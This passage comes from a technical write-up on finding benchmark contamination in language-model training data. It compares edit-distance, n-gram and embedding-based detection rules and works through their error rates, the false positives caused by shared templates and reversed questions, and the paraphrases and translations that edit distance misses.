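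The Reflection Team used normalised edit distance in tokens to check its pretraining data for near-duplicate documents after a MinHash filter. To find benchmark items in that data, it used 13-gram overlap rather than edit distance, and removed any document that contained at least 30% of an item's distinct 13-grams. This measure doesn't fall when the item is inside a long document. The team tested precision and recall before settling on these numbers, but the report doesn't include the results.

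### The OpenThoughts test

OpenThoughts, a project that builds open datasets for training reasoning models, published a more complete test. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, discarded a training sample if it met either of two conditions:

- Its similarity to a test question, based on the longest common subsequence in characters, was at least 75%.
- It shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question.

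To set these cut-offs, they built a set of 3,092 contaminated and 3,000 clean samples. The contaminated samples came from MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Some were exact copies, and the others had one of three kinds of alteration:

- A longer context around the question, for example an opening request for help with the problem.
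- Synonyms for several words, equivalent forms of numerical expressions, and new variable names.
- Different paragraph breaks, sentence order and punctuation.

Guha and colleagues wrote original questions by hand as the clean samples. They aimed for almost no misses and a modest number of false positives. The final rule missed 12 of the 3,092 contaminated samples, a recall of 99.6%, and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the clean ones, or about 42. Lowering the similarity threshold or shortening the token run raised the false-positive rate considerably.

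This documentation is unusually good for a rule that uses a form of edit distance, but it does not show how well the 75% threshold works by itself, because Guha and colleagues report results only for the two conditions together. The 13-token condition alone would catch many of the copies. Adding a longer context leaves the question intact, so any embedded question of 13 tokens or more shares a 13-token run with the original. Reordering sentences also leaves long runs inside them. The similarity condition matters most for the samples with synonyms and renamed variables, which the paper doesn't count separately.

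The error rates are probably too optimistic as well. The paper describes no separate test set, so the same samples seem to have been used for both tuning and the final count. The samples were also not all independent. The three benchmarks have at most 1,578 questions in the versions the paper lists, so the 3,092 contaminated samples must include several versions of many questions. None of the listed alterations is a full paraphrase or a translation. The hand-written clean questions may also be easier to tell apart from the benchmark questions than real exercises on the same topics would be.

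### Two formulas called indel similarity

Guha and colleagues call their measure normalised indel similarity, but their printed formula divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the longer string. Indel similarity normally means twice the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the sum of the two strings' lengths.

Suppose a training sample of 160 characters contains a 100-character benchmark item word for word. The longest common subsequence has 100 characters, so the printed formula gives 100/160, or 0.625, and the usual one gives 200/260, or 0.77. A threshold of 75% therefore misses the copy under the printed formula and flags it under the usual one. At this threshold, the printed formula still flags a word-for-word copy when the added text is up to one third of the item's length, and the usual formula does so up to two thirds.

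One of the paper's examples of added context is a polite request of 35 characters, including the final space. Adding it to a 100-character question lowers the similarity to 0.74 under the printed formula but only to 0.85 under the usual one. The 13-token condition would probably still catch this copy, but a developer who used the 75% threshold without that condition would miss it under the printed formula.

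The choice of formula also affects false positives, because the usual formula gives a higher score to every pair of unequal length. The basic ratio in RapidFuzz, a popular string-matching library, is the usual indel similarity on the same 0 to 100 scale as the paper. A pipeline that uses this function with a cut-off of 75 therefore applies a looser rule than the one printed in the paper. Anyone who reuses the threshold should check both the formula and the cut-off in the code they run.

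### Error rates and the base rate

A false-positive rate of 1.4% looks small next to a recall of 99.6%. About half of the OpenThoughts test samples were contaminated, though, and in a real corpus nearly all samples are clean. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

If 1 in 10,000 of one million training samples is contaminated, the rule flags almost all of the 100 contaminated samples. It also flags 1.4% of the 999,900 clean ones, or about 14,000, so only 0.7% of the flagged samples are contaminated. The table applies the same two error rates to other base rates.

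| Base rate | Contaminated samples flagged per million | Clean samples flagged per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,961 | 13,860 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 996 | 13,986 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 13,999 | 0.7% |

A rule with low precision may still be worth using. A project with plenty of data can do without 1.4% of it, and by the calculation above, removing that much may be worthwhile. Low precision becomes harmful when someone reports the flagged share as the amount of contamination. In the last row, the rule flags 1.41% of the samples, 141 times the true base rate.

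If both error rates are known, a developer can correct the estimate with

π = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

However, the correction is very sensitive to f when the base rate is low. The 42 false positives among 3,000 clean samples are consistent with a true f of about 1.0% to 1.9%, so a flagged share of 1.41% could mean that anywhere from 0% to 0.4% of the samples are contaminated.

Reaching 90% precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 90,000. To show with 95% confidence that a rule meets this rate, a developer would have to run it on about 270,000 clean samples without a single false positive. That is too many questions to write by hand, but a developer can draw them from a corpus that predates the benchmark.

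Rules for web documents do reach very low false-positive rates. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining corpus, reports that decon, the n-gram tool described earlier, flagged 243 of about 62 million documents. Its false-positive rate on that corpus was therefore at most about four in a million. At a rate of 1.4%, it would have wrongly flagged some 870,000 documents. *FLUX* calls the flagged share the contamination rate, but the real rate could be lower, because the 243 documents may include false positives, or higher, because the search may have missed edited copies.

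A second check can raise precision without raising the threshold. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a paper on two Nvidia models, describes a loose filter followed by a judge. The filter looks for shared n-grams of 8 and 13 words and for similar embeddings. It sends a pair to the judge if the n-gram overlap is at least 0.5 or the embedding similarity is at least 0.75. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts, labels their relationship and rates its severity. The pipeline removes the sample only if the label counts as contamination and the severity is at least 3.

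Xin tested a similar combination of exact matches, verdicts from a language model and fixed rules for pairs that the model hadn't judged. The combination had 98% precision on the test pairs and found 98% of the contaminated candidates. An edit-distance threshold could serve as the first stage in the same way. The model's errors still matter when the base rate is low. If a model wrongly confirmed 1% of the 14,000 false positives in the example above, 140 clean samples would remain flagged alongside at most 100 contaminated ones.

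### Choosing a threshold by its effect on scores

Labelled pairs show whether a training text resembles a benchmark item closely enough to count as a copy, but not whether the copy helped the model. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, proposed ConTAM, which compares detection rules and thresholds by how much the copies they flag helped the model. It needs a trained model and access to its training data, but no labels.

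ConTAM is based on the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that the rule leaves unflagged. If q is the flagged share of the benchmark, the gain can also be written as

gain = q × (score on flagged items − score on unflagged items).

So a large difference on two flagged items adds very little to the gain. Singh and colleagues assume that a rule and threshold with a higher gain identify contamination better.

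To see the effect of errors, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 200 of them contaminated. The model solves 80% of the contaminated items and 60% of the others, so it scores 64% overall. For the table, we assume that the errors are unrelated to item difficulty.

| Items flagged | Score on unflagged items | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 contaminated items | 60.0% | 4.0 points |
| 100 of the contaminated items | 62.2% | 1.8 points |
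| All 200 contaminated items and 200 others | 60.0% | 4.0 points |
| 200 uncontaminated items only | 65.0% | −1.0 points |

Missing half the copies reduces the estimated gain by more than half, because the missed copies raise the score on the supposedly clean items. Flagging 200 extra items at random doesn't change the expected gain. The gain is therefore useful for detecting a threshold that is too strict, but much less useful for detecting one that is too loose. A loose threshold mainly adds noise, since fewer unflagged items remain. At a true score of 60%, the standard error is 1.7 points for 800 items and 6.9 points for 50. ConTAM adds a statistical test based on z-scores and examines how the gain changes across the range of thresholds.

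Singh and colleagues applied ConTAM to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from Llama 1 and three from Pythia. They compared four rules, none of which uses edit distance. Two measure the share of an item's tokens or n-grams that occur in the training data. A third finds a run of at least n matching tokens and extends it as far as possible, skipping a limited number of substituted tokens. The fourth, which they introduced, does the same but counts only the longest match.

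Their main findings were:

- **Run length.** Short runs worked better on almost every benchmark. Values of n above 8 missed contamination that affected the scores.
- **Frequency.** A single occurrence in the training data could matter, so ignoring rare matches also led to misses.
- **Longest match.** Counting only the longest match generally worked better than adding up all the matches. An item made of common phrases can have matches all over a corpus although no document contains the item itself.
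- **Model size.** Larger models benefited more from contamination where they still had room to improve, so the best threshold depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

They concluded that many reports on well-known models had underestimated the effect of contamination, probably because the reports' rules missed too many copies. This suggests that the common choice of 13-token runs is too strict.

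The rule that skips substitutions is the closest of the four to edit distance, but it still needs an unbroken run of n matching tokens to start from. If each word is one token and n is 8, it misses the buns version of the baker's problem, whose longest shared run is seven words, no matter how many substitutions it can skip.

The same method can calibrate an edit-distance threshold. For each benchmark item, a program records the highest edit similarity to any passage in the training data. The developer then lowers the threshold in steps, recalculating the gain each time. If the gain rises as the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and then levels off, the copies between those values probably helped the model, and the matches below 0.80 added little. The developer still needs labelled pairs to find out how many of those weaker matches are false positives.

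### Limits of the estimated gain

Singh and colleagues note that an analysis like this, done after training, can only show a correlation. Flagged items may be easier, which was also a possible explanation for Riddell, Ni and Cohan's results on short programs. In the example above, an uncontaminated model would show the same 4-point gain if the 200 flagged items were easy enough for it to solve 80% of them.

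One way to check is to score a second model of similar ability whose training data did not contain the copies. If it also does 20 points better on the flagged items, their difficulty explains the gap. A more direct test is to train two copies of a model, one with the benchmark items and one without, as in the *LeakScale* experiment. This takes a lot of compute for large models, and Singh and colleagues point out that one extensive study of this kind was limited to models of 124 million parameters. Adding the items in a later training stage takes less compute, but they note that it shows the effect of copies scattered through a pretraining corpus less clearly.

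Picking the threshold with the highest gain also tends to exaggerate the effect. With several rules, many thresholds and a small benchmark, some combination of rule and threshold will show a large gain by luck. As with labelled pairs, a developer can choose the threshold on half of the benchmark items and estimate the gain on the other half. That works for MMLU, but half of an AIME set is only 15 problems, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

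Copies that the rule can't find, such as heavily reworded questions, cause the opposite error by shrinking the estimated gain if they helped the model. A small estimated gain for an edit-distance threshold is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

A developer who wants to remove copies before training also can't measure the gain, because there is no model yet to score. The developer could train a smaller model on the same data and score that instead, but smaller models gain less from contamination, so a threshold chosen this way may be too strict for the full-size model and leave harmful copies in the data.

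## What false positives look like

Reading the pairs that a threshold wrongly flags shows why it flagged them, and different causes need different fixes. The examples below use a threshold of 0.8 on word-level Levenshtein similarity, normalized by the longer text's length and ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Contamination here means the same question with the same answer, so template variants count as false positives, although not everyone agrees.

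### Shared instructions, passages and code

Exams often put the same words around every question. An invented true-or-false item might read:

> Consider the two statements below and choose the option that describes them correctly. Statement 1: Whales are mammals. Statement 2: Spiders are insects. A. True, True B. False, False C. True, False D. False, True

If the statements become "Copper conducts electricity" and "Diamonds contain carbon", the subject is different and the correct answer changes from C to A. But 29 of the 35 words stay the same, so the similarity is 0.83 and the threshold flags the pair.

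Reading-comprehension benchmarks print a passage before each question, which has the same effect. Suppose the passage is "A lighthouse opened on the island in 1874. Its first keeper, Ada Moll, lived there for eleven years, and the light went electric in 1962." One item asks "Who was the first keeper?" and another asks "When did the light go electric?" The two items are 5 edits apart and the longer has 31 words, so their similarity is 0.84. A web page that contains only the passage has a similarity of 0.83 to the first item, but a model trained on that page has seen only text that the benchmark provides with the question anyway.

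In code, the shared text is usually a common way of doing something. This Python function adds up a list:

```
def f(values):
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result += v
    return result
```

Changing the function's 0 to 1 and its plus sign to an asterisk makes it multiply the numbers instead of adding them. The function has 88 characters, counting spaces and line breaks, so the two versions have a character similarity of 0.98.

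In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) searched their training corpus of about 346 million documents for benchmark items, using 13-gram overlap rather than edit distance. The search flagged 341,554 documents for HumanEval and 303,558 for MBPP, far more than for any other benchmark. The researchers attributed these matches to common snippets in the corpus's source code rather than to leaked test items. To check, they removed every MBPP problem with a match, which left 331 of the 500, and the model's score stayed at 0.38. If the matches had been copies that helped the model, the score should have fallen. The comparison didn't include HumanEval.

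### Why a long template passes any threshold

Suppose two texts open with the same p characters, and the longer one continues for n more. As shown earlier, a shared opening doesn't affect the distance, so only the remainders count. The distance between them is at most n, even if they have nothing in common, because one can substitute every character of the shorter remainder and insert the rest. The longer text has p + n characters, so

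similarity ≥ 1 − n/(p + n) = p/(p + n).

The bound still holds if n is only an upper limit on the remainders' length, because a shorter remainder makes p/(p + n) larger. It also holds when the texts share an ending, and for LCS distance divided by the summed lengths. In the true-or-false pair, the shared words surround two gaps, each the same length in both texts, and the same calculation gives 29/35, or 0.83.

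A pair always passes a threshold t if p is at least tn/(1 − t), which is 4n for a threshold of 0.8, 9n for 0.9 and 19n for 0.95. So for any threshold below 1, a long enough template makes all the questions that use it match one another.

Real questions resemble each other a little by chance, so they need less shared text to reach the threshold than questions with nothing in common. If two items share p characters of instructions, and their questions are each n characters long with a similarity of s, the whole items have a similarity of (p + sn)/(p + n). With s = 0.25, a plausible chance level for English, they reach a threshold of 0.8 when p = 2.75n. Two unrelated 100-character questions would therefore be flagged as near-duplicates if they shared 275 characters of instructions.

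The fix is to delete the template from both texts and calculate the similarity using only the remaining text and its length. This lowers the similarity from 0.83 to 0 for the true-or-false pair and from 0.84 to 0.17 for the two lighthouse items. An exact copy still scores 1.

A developer should delete only text known to be a template, such as a long passage that appears in many items of the same benchmark. Deleting everything the two texts share and dividing the edit distance by the length of what remains would make real copies, such as the buns version of the baker's problem, look too different to flag.

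Deleting the template makes the threshold stricter for real copies too. If a 100-character question follows 400 characters of template instructions, a threshold of 0.8 on the whole text allows 100 edits, enough to replace the entire question. Without the template, it allows 20. The minimum lengths discussed earlier apply to the remaining text, which may be very short, rather than to the original item.

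### One small edit, another question

Template removal does not help with pairs that differ only in a few important words. Changing one word in a text of L words lowers the similarity by 1/L, whichever word it is. If the text has at least five words, a copy with one word changed will therefore always meet a similarity threshold of 0.8.

Short generic questions produce the simplest false positives. One MMLU item asks "What factors increase the likelihood of burnout?", and *SoftMatcha 2* matched it to a web article headed "What Factors Increase the Risk of Burnout?" The similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. Anyone writing about burnout could have chosen that heading without seeing MMLU.

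One word can also reverse a question. "Which of the following is a renewable source of energy?" and "Which of the following is NOT a renewable source of energy?" have a similarity of 10/11, or 0.91, but the right answer to one is a wrong answer to the other. In a real example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the item "Which form of energy can travel through a vacuum?" matches a web question about which form "Cannot travel through vacuum". Their similarity is 0.78 in words but 0.90 in characters, because "can" and "cannot" share three letters.

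The remaining kind of false positive is the template variant. An item in MATH, a set of competition problems, starts "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11" and asks for the larger number. The corpus contains a problem that differs only in having 139 and 19 as the numbers, "while" in place of "and", and one fewer "the". These four edits in 20 words give a similarity of exactly 0.80, but the answer is 18 for the benchmark item and 79 for the corpus problem.

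| Kind of false positive | Similarity | After deleting the template |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and options (whales and copper) | 0.83 | 0 |
| Same passage, different question (lighthouse) | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Common code (sum and product, in characters) | 0.98 | 0.98, unless the list of templates includes the loop |
| Short generic question (burnout) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Reversed meaning (renewable energy) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
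| Other numbers (sum of two numbers) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The buns version, a real copy, also has a similarity of 0.80. Every false positive in the table scores at least that high, so any threshold that flags the copy would also flag all of them.

### What manual checks found

In an early check of this kind, OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data in 2020 for 13-gram overlaps with benchmark items. This rule flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that it flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. In every match OpenAI's researchers inspected, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers.

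The rule also flagged a quarter of a German-English translation test, but the matches were mostly fragments of news in one language, and none paired a sentence with its translation. In reversed-word puzzles such as "alaok = koala", the rule looked for runs of only two words and mainly found palindromes such as "kayak = kayak". Removing these trivial cases made the test harder, so the score fell for a reason unrelated to leakage.

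Some heavily flagged benchmarks really had leaked. The training data included 132 Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) in a different format from the test. It also contained nearly all of several language-modelling benchmarks. A reader could not have distinguished these cases from the reading-comprehension ones by the flagged share alone.

The check in *SoftMatcha 2* comes closer to an edit-distance threshold. Its search compares the meanings of words and allows substitutions, insertions and deletions. The researchers read all 36 items that this search flagged and exact matching missed. They labelled 7 as false positives, 11 as template leakage and 18 as semantic contamination. Most of the 18 were near-duplicates with a comma or a small word changed.

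Several of the seven matched only because their wording happens to be similar. One item asks for the mass of a carbon atom with 6 protons, 7 neutrons and 6 electrons. It matched a definition of the atomic mass unit that mentions a carbon atom with six of each. The closest passage is three edits from the 17-word question, a similarity of 0.82, so an edit-distance threshold of 0.8 would also wrongly flag it. Another item consists only of a phrase about electrical stimulation of the brain for chronic pain, and the same phrase occurs in a report on 48 patients.

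In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks they had generated for AI agents that work through a command line with 3,251 items from 12 benchmarks. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed 190 candidate pairs and found no contamination. It counted direct copies, minor paraphrases and tasks that differed only in renamed entities as contamination, but not shared tools, terminology or working methods.

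This result is weak evidence about the precision of a threshold, because the pairs did not have to pass one. Zou and colleagues took the nearest neighbours for each benchmark, however distant, so they would have had pairs to examine even if the corpus were clean. No pair shared a run of 13 tokens, and the highest Jaccard index for 5-grams was 0.006.

In their comparison, a looser search for shared runs of 8 tokens, with mathematical symbols counted as tokens, found 405 pairs. Of these, 210 involved a benchmark of 250 cipher puzzles. These may be another case of the boilerplate problem, because each puzzle's text includes the cipher's rule as well as the question, and one phrase in a rule may have matched once for every question that uses it.

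### The dispute over template variants

*SoftMatcha 2* treats the sum-of-two-numbers pair as contamination. The web page solves its version of the problem, so a model trained on it has seen the whole method and only needs to substitute new numbers. *DVD* (2026) takes a similar view of altered items in general, which it calls "variant contamination". It tests a method for detecting training on such items, using models fine-tuned on variants written by a language model. It lists templated rewriting among the real-world sources that still need study.

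A test for verbatim copying would not count the pair, because the answers differ. Xin also counts removing such a text as a mistake. Many mathematics collections reuse a few templates, so a rule that removes every variant can remove a lot of legitimate practice material. In a sample of 80 training problems with at least one candidate match, an embedding-similarity threshold of 0.80 would have removed 59. Xin's reviewers judged 52 of these to be different problems from their candidate matches. Some were template variants, while others were merely related or had nothing in common.

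The disagreement is about what the score should measure. Practice on the same template is ordinary learning if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can apply a familiar method to new numbers. But if the model is supposed to find the method itself, a worked solution to a variant gives away most of the task. The first reading seems more reasonable for the sum-of-two-numbers problem, because it is a standard school algebra exercise that almost any large corpus will contain. The second is more convincing for an original olympiad problem.

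The choice has a large effect on measured precision. The table applies three definitions to the same 36 pairs.

| What counts as contamination | Pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies and template variants, as *SoftMatcha 2* labels them | 29 | 81% |
| Near-copies only | 18 | 50% |
| Near-copies only, read strictly | 13 | 36% |

The last row excludes five of the 18 pairs because the matching text doesn't contain the same question as the item. The matching texts in those pairs are the burnout heading, the vacuum question with "cannot", two historical quotations without the questions asked about them, and an article on the Kennewick Man skeleton that names the same law as the item.

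Even a single definition is hard to apply consistently. The researchers counted a match between "What is 123 / 8?" and a page about 163/4 as template leakage. But they called it a false positive when a question asking for the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55 matched a page that finds it for 30 and 56.

One of the 11 template variants is contamination under either view. An MMLU item describes two games with a fair coin and asks whether the player would rather flip it 30 or 300 times in each. In the web version, the player wins the second game with more than 60% heads instead of more than 80%. Fewer flips are better at either threshold, so the answer is the same. The two texts differ in one word out of 54, a similarity of 0.98, and a model that memorised the web version would get the item right.

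With separate labels for template variants, like Xin's, a developer can report precision both with and without them.

### Lists of common phrases

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* lists some of the common 13-word runs that its filter exempts. One is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", and another comes from the answer options in logic exam questions about whether two statements are equivalent or contradictory. A developer using edit distance could use the same list to delete these phrases from both texts before comparing them.

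A list only covers templates common enough to be on it, and it can miss a template if a word has changed. It can also hide real leaks, because a list compiled by frequency alone will exempt a benchmark item that thousands of pages have copied. GPT-3's practice of ignoring runs found in more than ten documents has the same weakness. Another exempted run in the Phi-4 list is "b e b a b e c c b d c e d", which looks like part of an answer key. Most such strings are harmless, but a filter that ignores them can't detect a leaked key.

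Phi-4's exemption covers only the first of the filter's two tests. The published algorithm has no list of exceptions for the second test, which counts shared 7-word runs, so an exempted phrase can still contribute to a match.

### Regular expressions and stop words

Nguyen and colleagues clean the benchmark text in several steps before searching for it:

- They delete stop words, which are frequent words such as "the" and "of" that say little about the subject.
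- They use regular expressions (search patterns that can match many similar strings) to filter out boilerplate, exam instructions and formatting.
- They drop every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's own training split, the part that developers may train on.

They then flag a document only if it shares at least three different 13-grams with a benchmark and these make up at least 0.1% of the document's 13-grams.

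The third cleaning step is a simple way to find templates, since the training and test questions of a benchmark usually have the same instructions. It doesn't work for benchmarks without a training split, such as HumanEval. Regular expressions work well for fixed wording like "choose the correct answer", but someone has to write a pattern for each variation, and patterns for exam instructions don't match a common loop in Python.

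Deleting stop words can lower or raise edit similarity. It lowers the score of the burnout pair from 0.86 to 0.75, because the shared "what", "the" and "of" no longer count. But many standard stop-word lists include "not". With such a list, the two questions about renewable energy become identical, and their similarity rises from 0.91 to 1. A developer who deletes stop words before computing edit distance should at least keep the negations.

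Under an n-gram rule, removing stop words causes a different problem because it can leave a question too short to match. The sum-of-two-numbers problem shrinks from 20 words to nine, too few for even one 13-gram. An item needs at least 15 words after cleaning to produce three different 13-grams on its own. The rule therefore avoids false positives on short questions partly because it cannot detect copies of them.

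### Checking the answer as well

Requiring the answers to match removes most reversed questions and template variants. For pairs that no language model has judged, Xin's best rule accepts an embedding similarity of 0.95 or more only if the two problems have the same final answer. This condition rejects the sum-of-two-numbers pair, whose answers are 18 and 79, and keeps the coin problem. For code, the equivalent is to run the benchmark's tests on the matching function. The function that multiplies would fail the tests for the one that adds.

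This check misses any copy without its answer, such as a question posted on a forum that got no reply. *K2-Horizon* uses a softer version that scores the question and answer separately, so a copy of the question alone can still count. The same answer can also be written in different forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2. Two unrelated four-option multiple-choice questions will have the same correct letter by chance about a quarter of the time, so comparing the text of the correct option is better.

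The *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives an example of a less obvious failure. In the benchmark item, the average weight of 10 oarsmen rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces one who weighs 53 kg, and the unknown is the new man's weight. In the training text, the new man weighs 71 kg and the unknown is the number of oarsmen. The final answers are 71 and 10, so comparing them would not flag the pair, even though the training question contains the benchmark's answer. An edit-distance threshold would also miss the pair, because the similarity is only 0.52. Phi-4's filter caught it because the two texts share a run of 13 words.

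### Reviewing the middle band

Another approach is to set two thresholds. The program removes everything above the upper one, keeps everything below the lower one, and sends the pairs in between to a person or a language model. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity language model, describes such a range for embedding similarity. Unrelated security texts often look alike because they share so much terminology, so the developers considered only candidates with a similarity of at least 0.8 and had a language model check some of them. Typical false positives were general discussions of security. The developers set the upper limit at 0.95, reasoning that exact matching would already have caught anything closer.

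For edit distance, the band for review should run from the lower threshold almost up to 1, with automatic removal only for texts that are identical after cleaning. A single changed word defeats an exact match, even though the pair can have a similarity of 0.98. Automatic removal above 0.95 isn't safe either, because the functions for adding and multiplying also score 0.98.

A wide band leaves many pairs to read, since even the OpenThoughts rule's 1.4% false-positive rate produces thousands of pairs in a large dataset. A language model can do most of this reading. In the sample of 80 problems, the rule that relied on a model's verdicts removed six. Xin's reviewers confirmed none of these removals as mistakes, though they were uncertain about one, and six removals are too few to show that the error rate is near zero. Across all sixteen collections, the same rule removed 1,314 problems, while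 the embedding threshold of 0.80 removed 16,067.

Reviewers need to see every match for a training text before they clear it, because a problem can be a harmless variant of one benchmark item and a copy of another. Xin therefore counted a removal as false only if all the text's candidate matches were clean. Xin also found that reviewers don't always agree. Reviewers never see pairs below the lower threshold, so any copies among them stay in the training data.

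## Semantic duplicates that edit distance misses

Edit distance finds a semantic duplicate only if its wording is close to the original's. Unless stated otherwise, the similarities below are word-level Levenshtein similarities, normalized by the length of the longer text.

### How rewording adds edits

Each synonym counts as one edit, so a threshold of 0.8 allows one replaced word in five. Ordinary rewording soon exceeds that limit, because a new verb or sentence structure usually changes the small words around it too.

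Changing the story around a problem adds one edit for each occurrence of a replaced noun. If the baker with trays of rolls becomes a florist with vases of roses, the sums and the answer stay the same. Only three different words change, but "rolls" occurs three times, so the distance is 5 and the similarity is 0.75. A full retelling may share only the numbers with the original.

Moving a block of text takes a deletion and an insertion for each word. If a 60-word item consists of two 30-word halves with no words in common, swapping the halves takes 60 edits and the similarity is 0. N-gram overlap handles this case much better, since the swap preserves 36 of the item's 48 13-grams.

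Edit distance can also miss duplicates whose lists have been shuffled. Suppose a logic puzzle consists of six equally long clues with no words in common. Its similarity to a shuffled copy is at most the share of clues that can stay in the same relative order, which averages 0.52 over all 720 possible orders. Only 26 orders keep five or more clues in the same relative order, so a threshold of 0.8 misses at least 96% of the 720. Real clues share some wording, which raises the similarity. Sorting the clues alphabetically in both texts before comparing them removes the problem, as long as the clues still begin with the same words.

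Translating a benchmark item leaves little of its text unchanged except numbers, names and formulas. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues matched an MBPP task about sorting a dictionary by value to a Chinese comment followed by a line of code in Olmo 3's training data.

Code in another programming language shares some symbols with the original. Another MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and the corpus contains a C function for it. Split at spaces, the Python solution has 17 pieces and the C function has 11. The edit distance between them is 14, which gives a similarity of 0.18. The C function returns three quarters of the true volume because dividing the integer 4 by the integer 3 gives 1 in C, although the same formula would be correct in Python. The language model that judged the pair still labelled it equivalent.

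### A paraphrase that scores below a reversal

The MATH test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" Yang and colleagues found a paraphrase in the MATH training set: "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The answer to both is 81. Each question has nine words, counting "three-digit" and "3-digit" as one word each, and the word-level edit distance between them is 5, which gives a similarity of 0.44.

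Inserting "not" before "multiples" reverses the question and changes the answer to 819. That takes one edit, and the longer text has ten words, so the similarity is 0.90. Any threshold low enough to flag the paraphrase also flags the reversal.

If inserting one "not" reverses an item's meaning, the reversed version always scores as more similar to the original than a paraphrase two or more word edits away. If the original has L words and the paraphrase is k edits away, where k is at least 2, the longer of the two texts has at most L + k words, because each edit adds at most one. The paraphrase's similarity is then at most 1 − k/(L + k), or L/(L + k). The reversed version's similarity is L/(L + 1), which is higher.

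Requiring the same answer would remove the reversal, but the threshold would still have to fall to 0.44. If two random words match 1 time in 100, as assumed in the calculation of chance matches, a nine-word item will match an unrelated nine-word passage in exactly four positions about 1.2 times in a million. In 100 million such passages, those matches alone would produce about 120 false positives for one item. Real questions would produce many more, because many start with "How many".

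### The rephrased benchmarks of 2023

Yang and colleagues measured how much training on rewritten benchmark items can help a model on the originals. They had a language model such as GPT-4 rewrite the items, checked each result with a detector such as n-gram overlap, and asked for another version if the detector still found a match. For code, they also translated the Python solutions into other programming languages.

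| Model and benchmark | Before | Trained on rewritten items | Trained on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C) |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | not tested |

These gains are close to a worst case. For MMLU, the models trained on the rewritten test set 16 times, whereas a real corpus would contain a few copies among billions of other texts. The experiments also had no held-out items, so they can't show whether the models memorised answers or got better at that type of question.

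Yang and colleagues compared detectors on sets of 200 pairs, half of them rewritten items and half random pairs. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the detector found no copies. The ranges cover three MMLU subjects.

| Detector | MMLU, reworded | MMLU, in Chinese | HumanEval, reworded Python | HumanEval, in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
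| Shared run of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 | not tested | not tested |
| Embedding search, then a model as judge | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.97 |

The zeros in the first row are partly a result of the design, because the rewriting procedure rejected versions that n-gram overlap could find. The detectors did not include edit distance, which might have caught some of the lighter rewordings, where only scattered words change. The random pairs are easy negatives, so they probably also raised all the nonzero scores.

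Yang and colleagues then ran the search with a judge on public training data. It found matches for 18.9% of HumanEval in a sample of the Stack and for 15.4% of the MATH test set in MathInstruct. Not all of these matches were semantic duplicates. The four MathInstruct examples they print copy test questions word for word and add a request to write a program at the end, so edit distance with free ends would find all four at a distance of 0.

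### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a larger and more recent corpus. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its task is enough to solve the benchmark item. This includes more general tasks, such as sorting a list of any length when the benchmark item asks for a list of five elements to be sorted.

The researchers computed embeddings for every text in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes, which took two days on eight H100 GPUs. For each benchmark item, they ranked the texts in each of the five datasets by similarity. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash either the top 100 from each dataset or a random 100 from the top 0.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged.

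Every MBPP item and 76% of items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, had at least one semantic duplicate among their top 100 matches per dataset. Duplicates were often well down the ranking. Only 28% of CodeForces items had one as their closest match, so checking only the closest match would miss most items with duplicates. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require reasoning.

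Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that pose the same task, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the corpus task was more general. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of each kind of non-duplicate.

They conclude that their figures are lower bounds, because the judge misses more duplicates than it wrongly accepts. That argument is weaker for the share of items with at least one duplicate, where a single false positive is enough. The judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs, so an item with 500 candidates and no real duplicate would have about 22 false ones on average before the second model's check. They give no error rate for that check. The 100% figure is still believable, because almost any large collection of code will contain tasks as elementary as MBPP's. The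 CodeForces figure is better supported, since the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs there.

### Which kinds of duplicate edit distance could find

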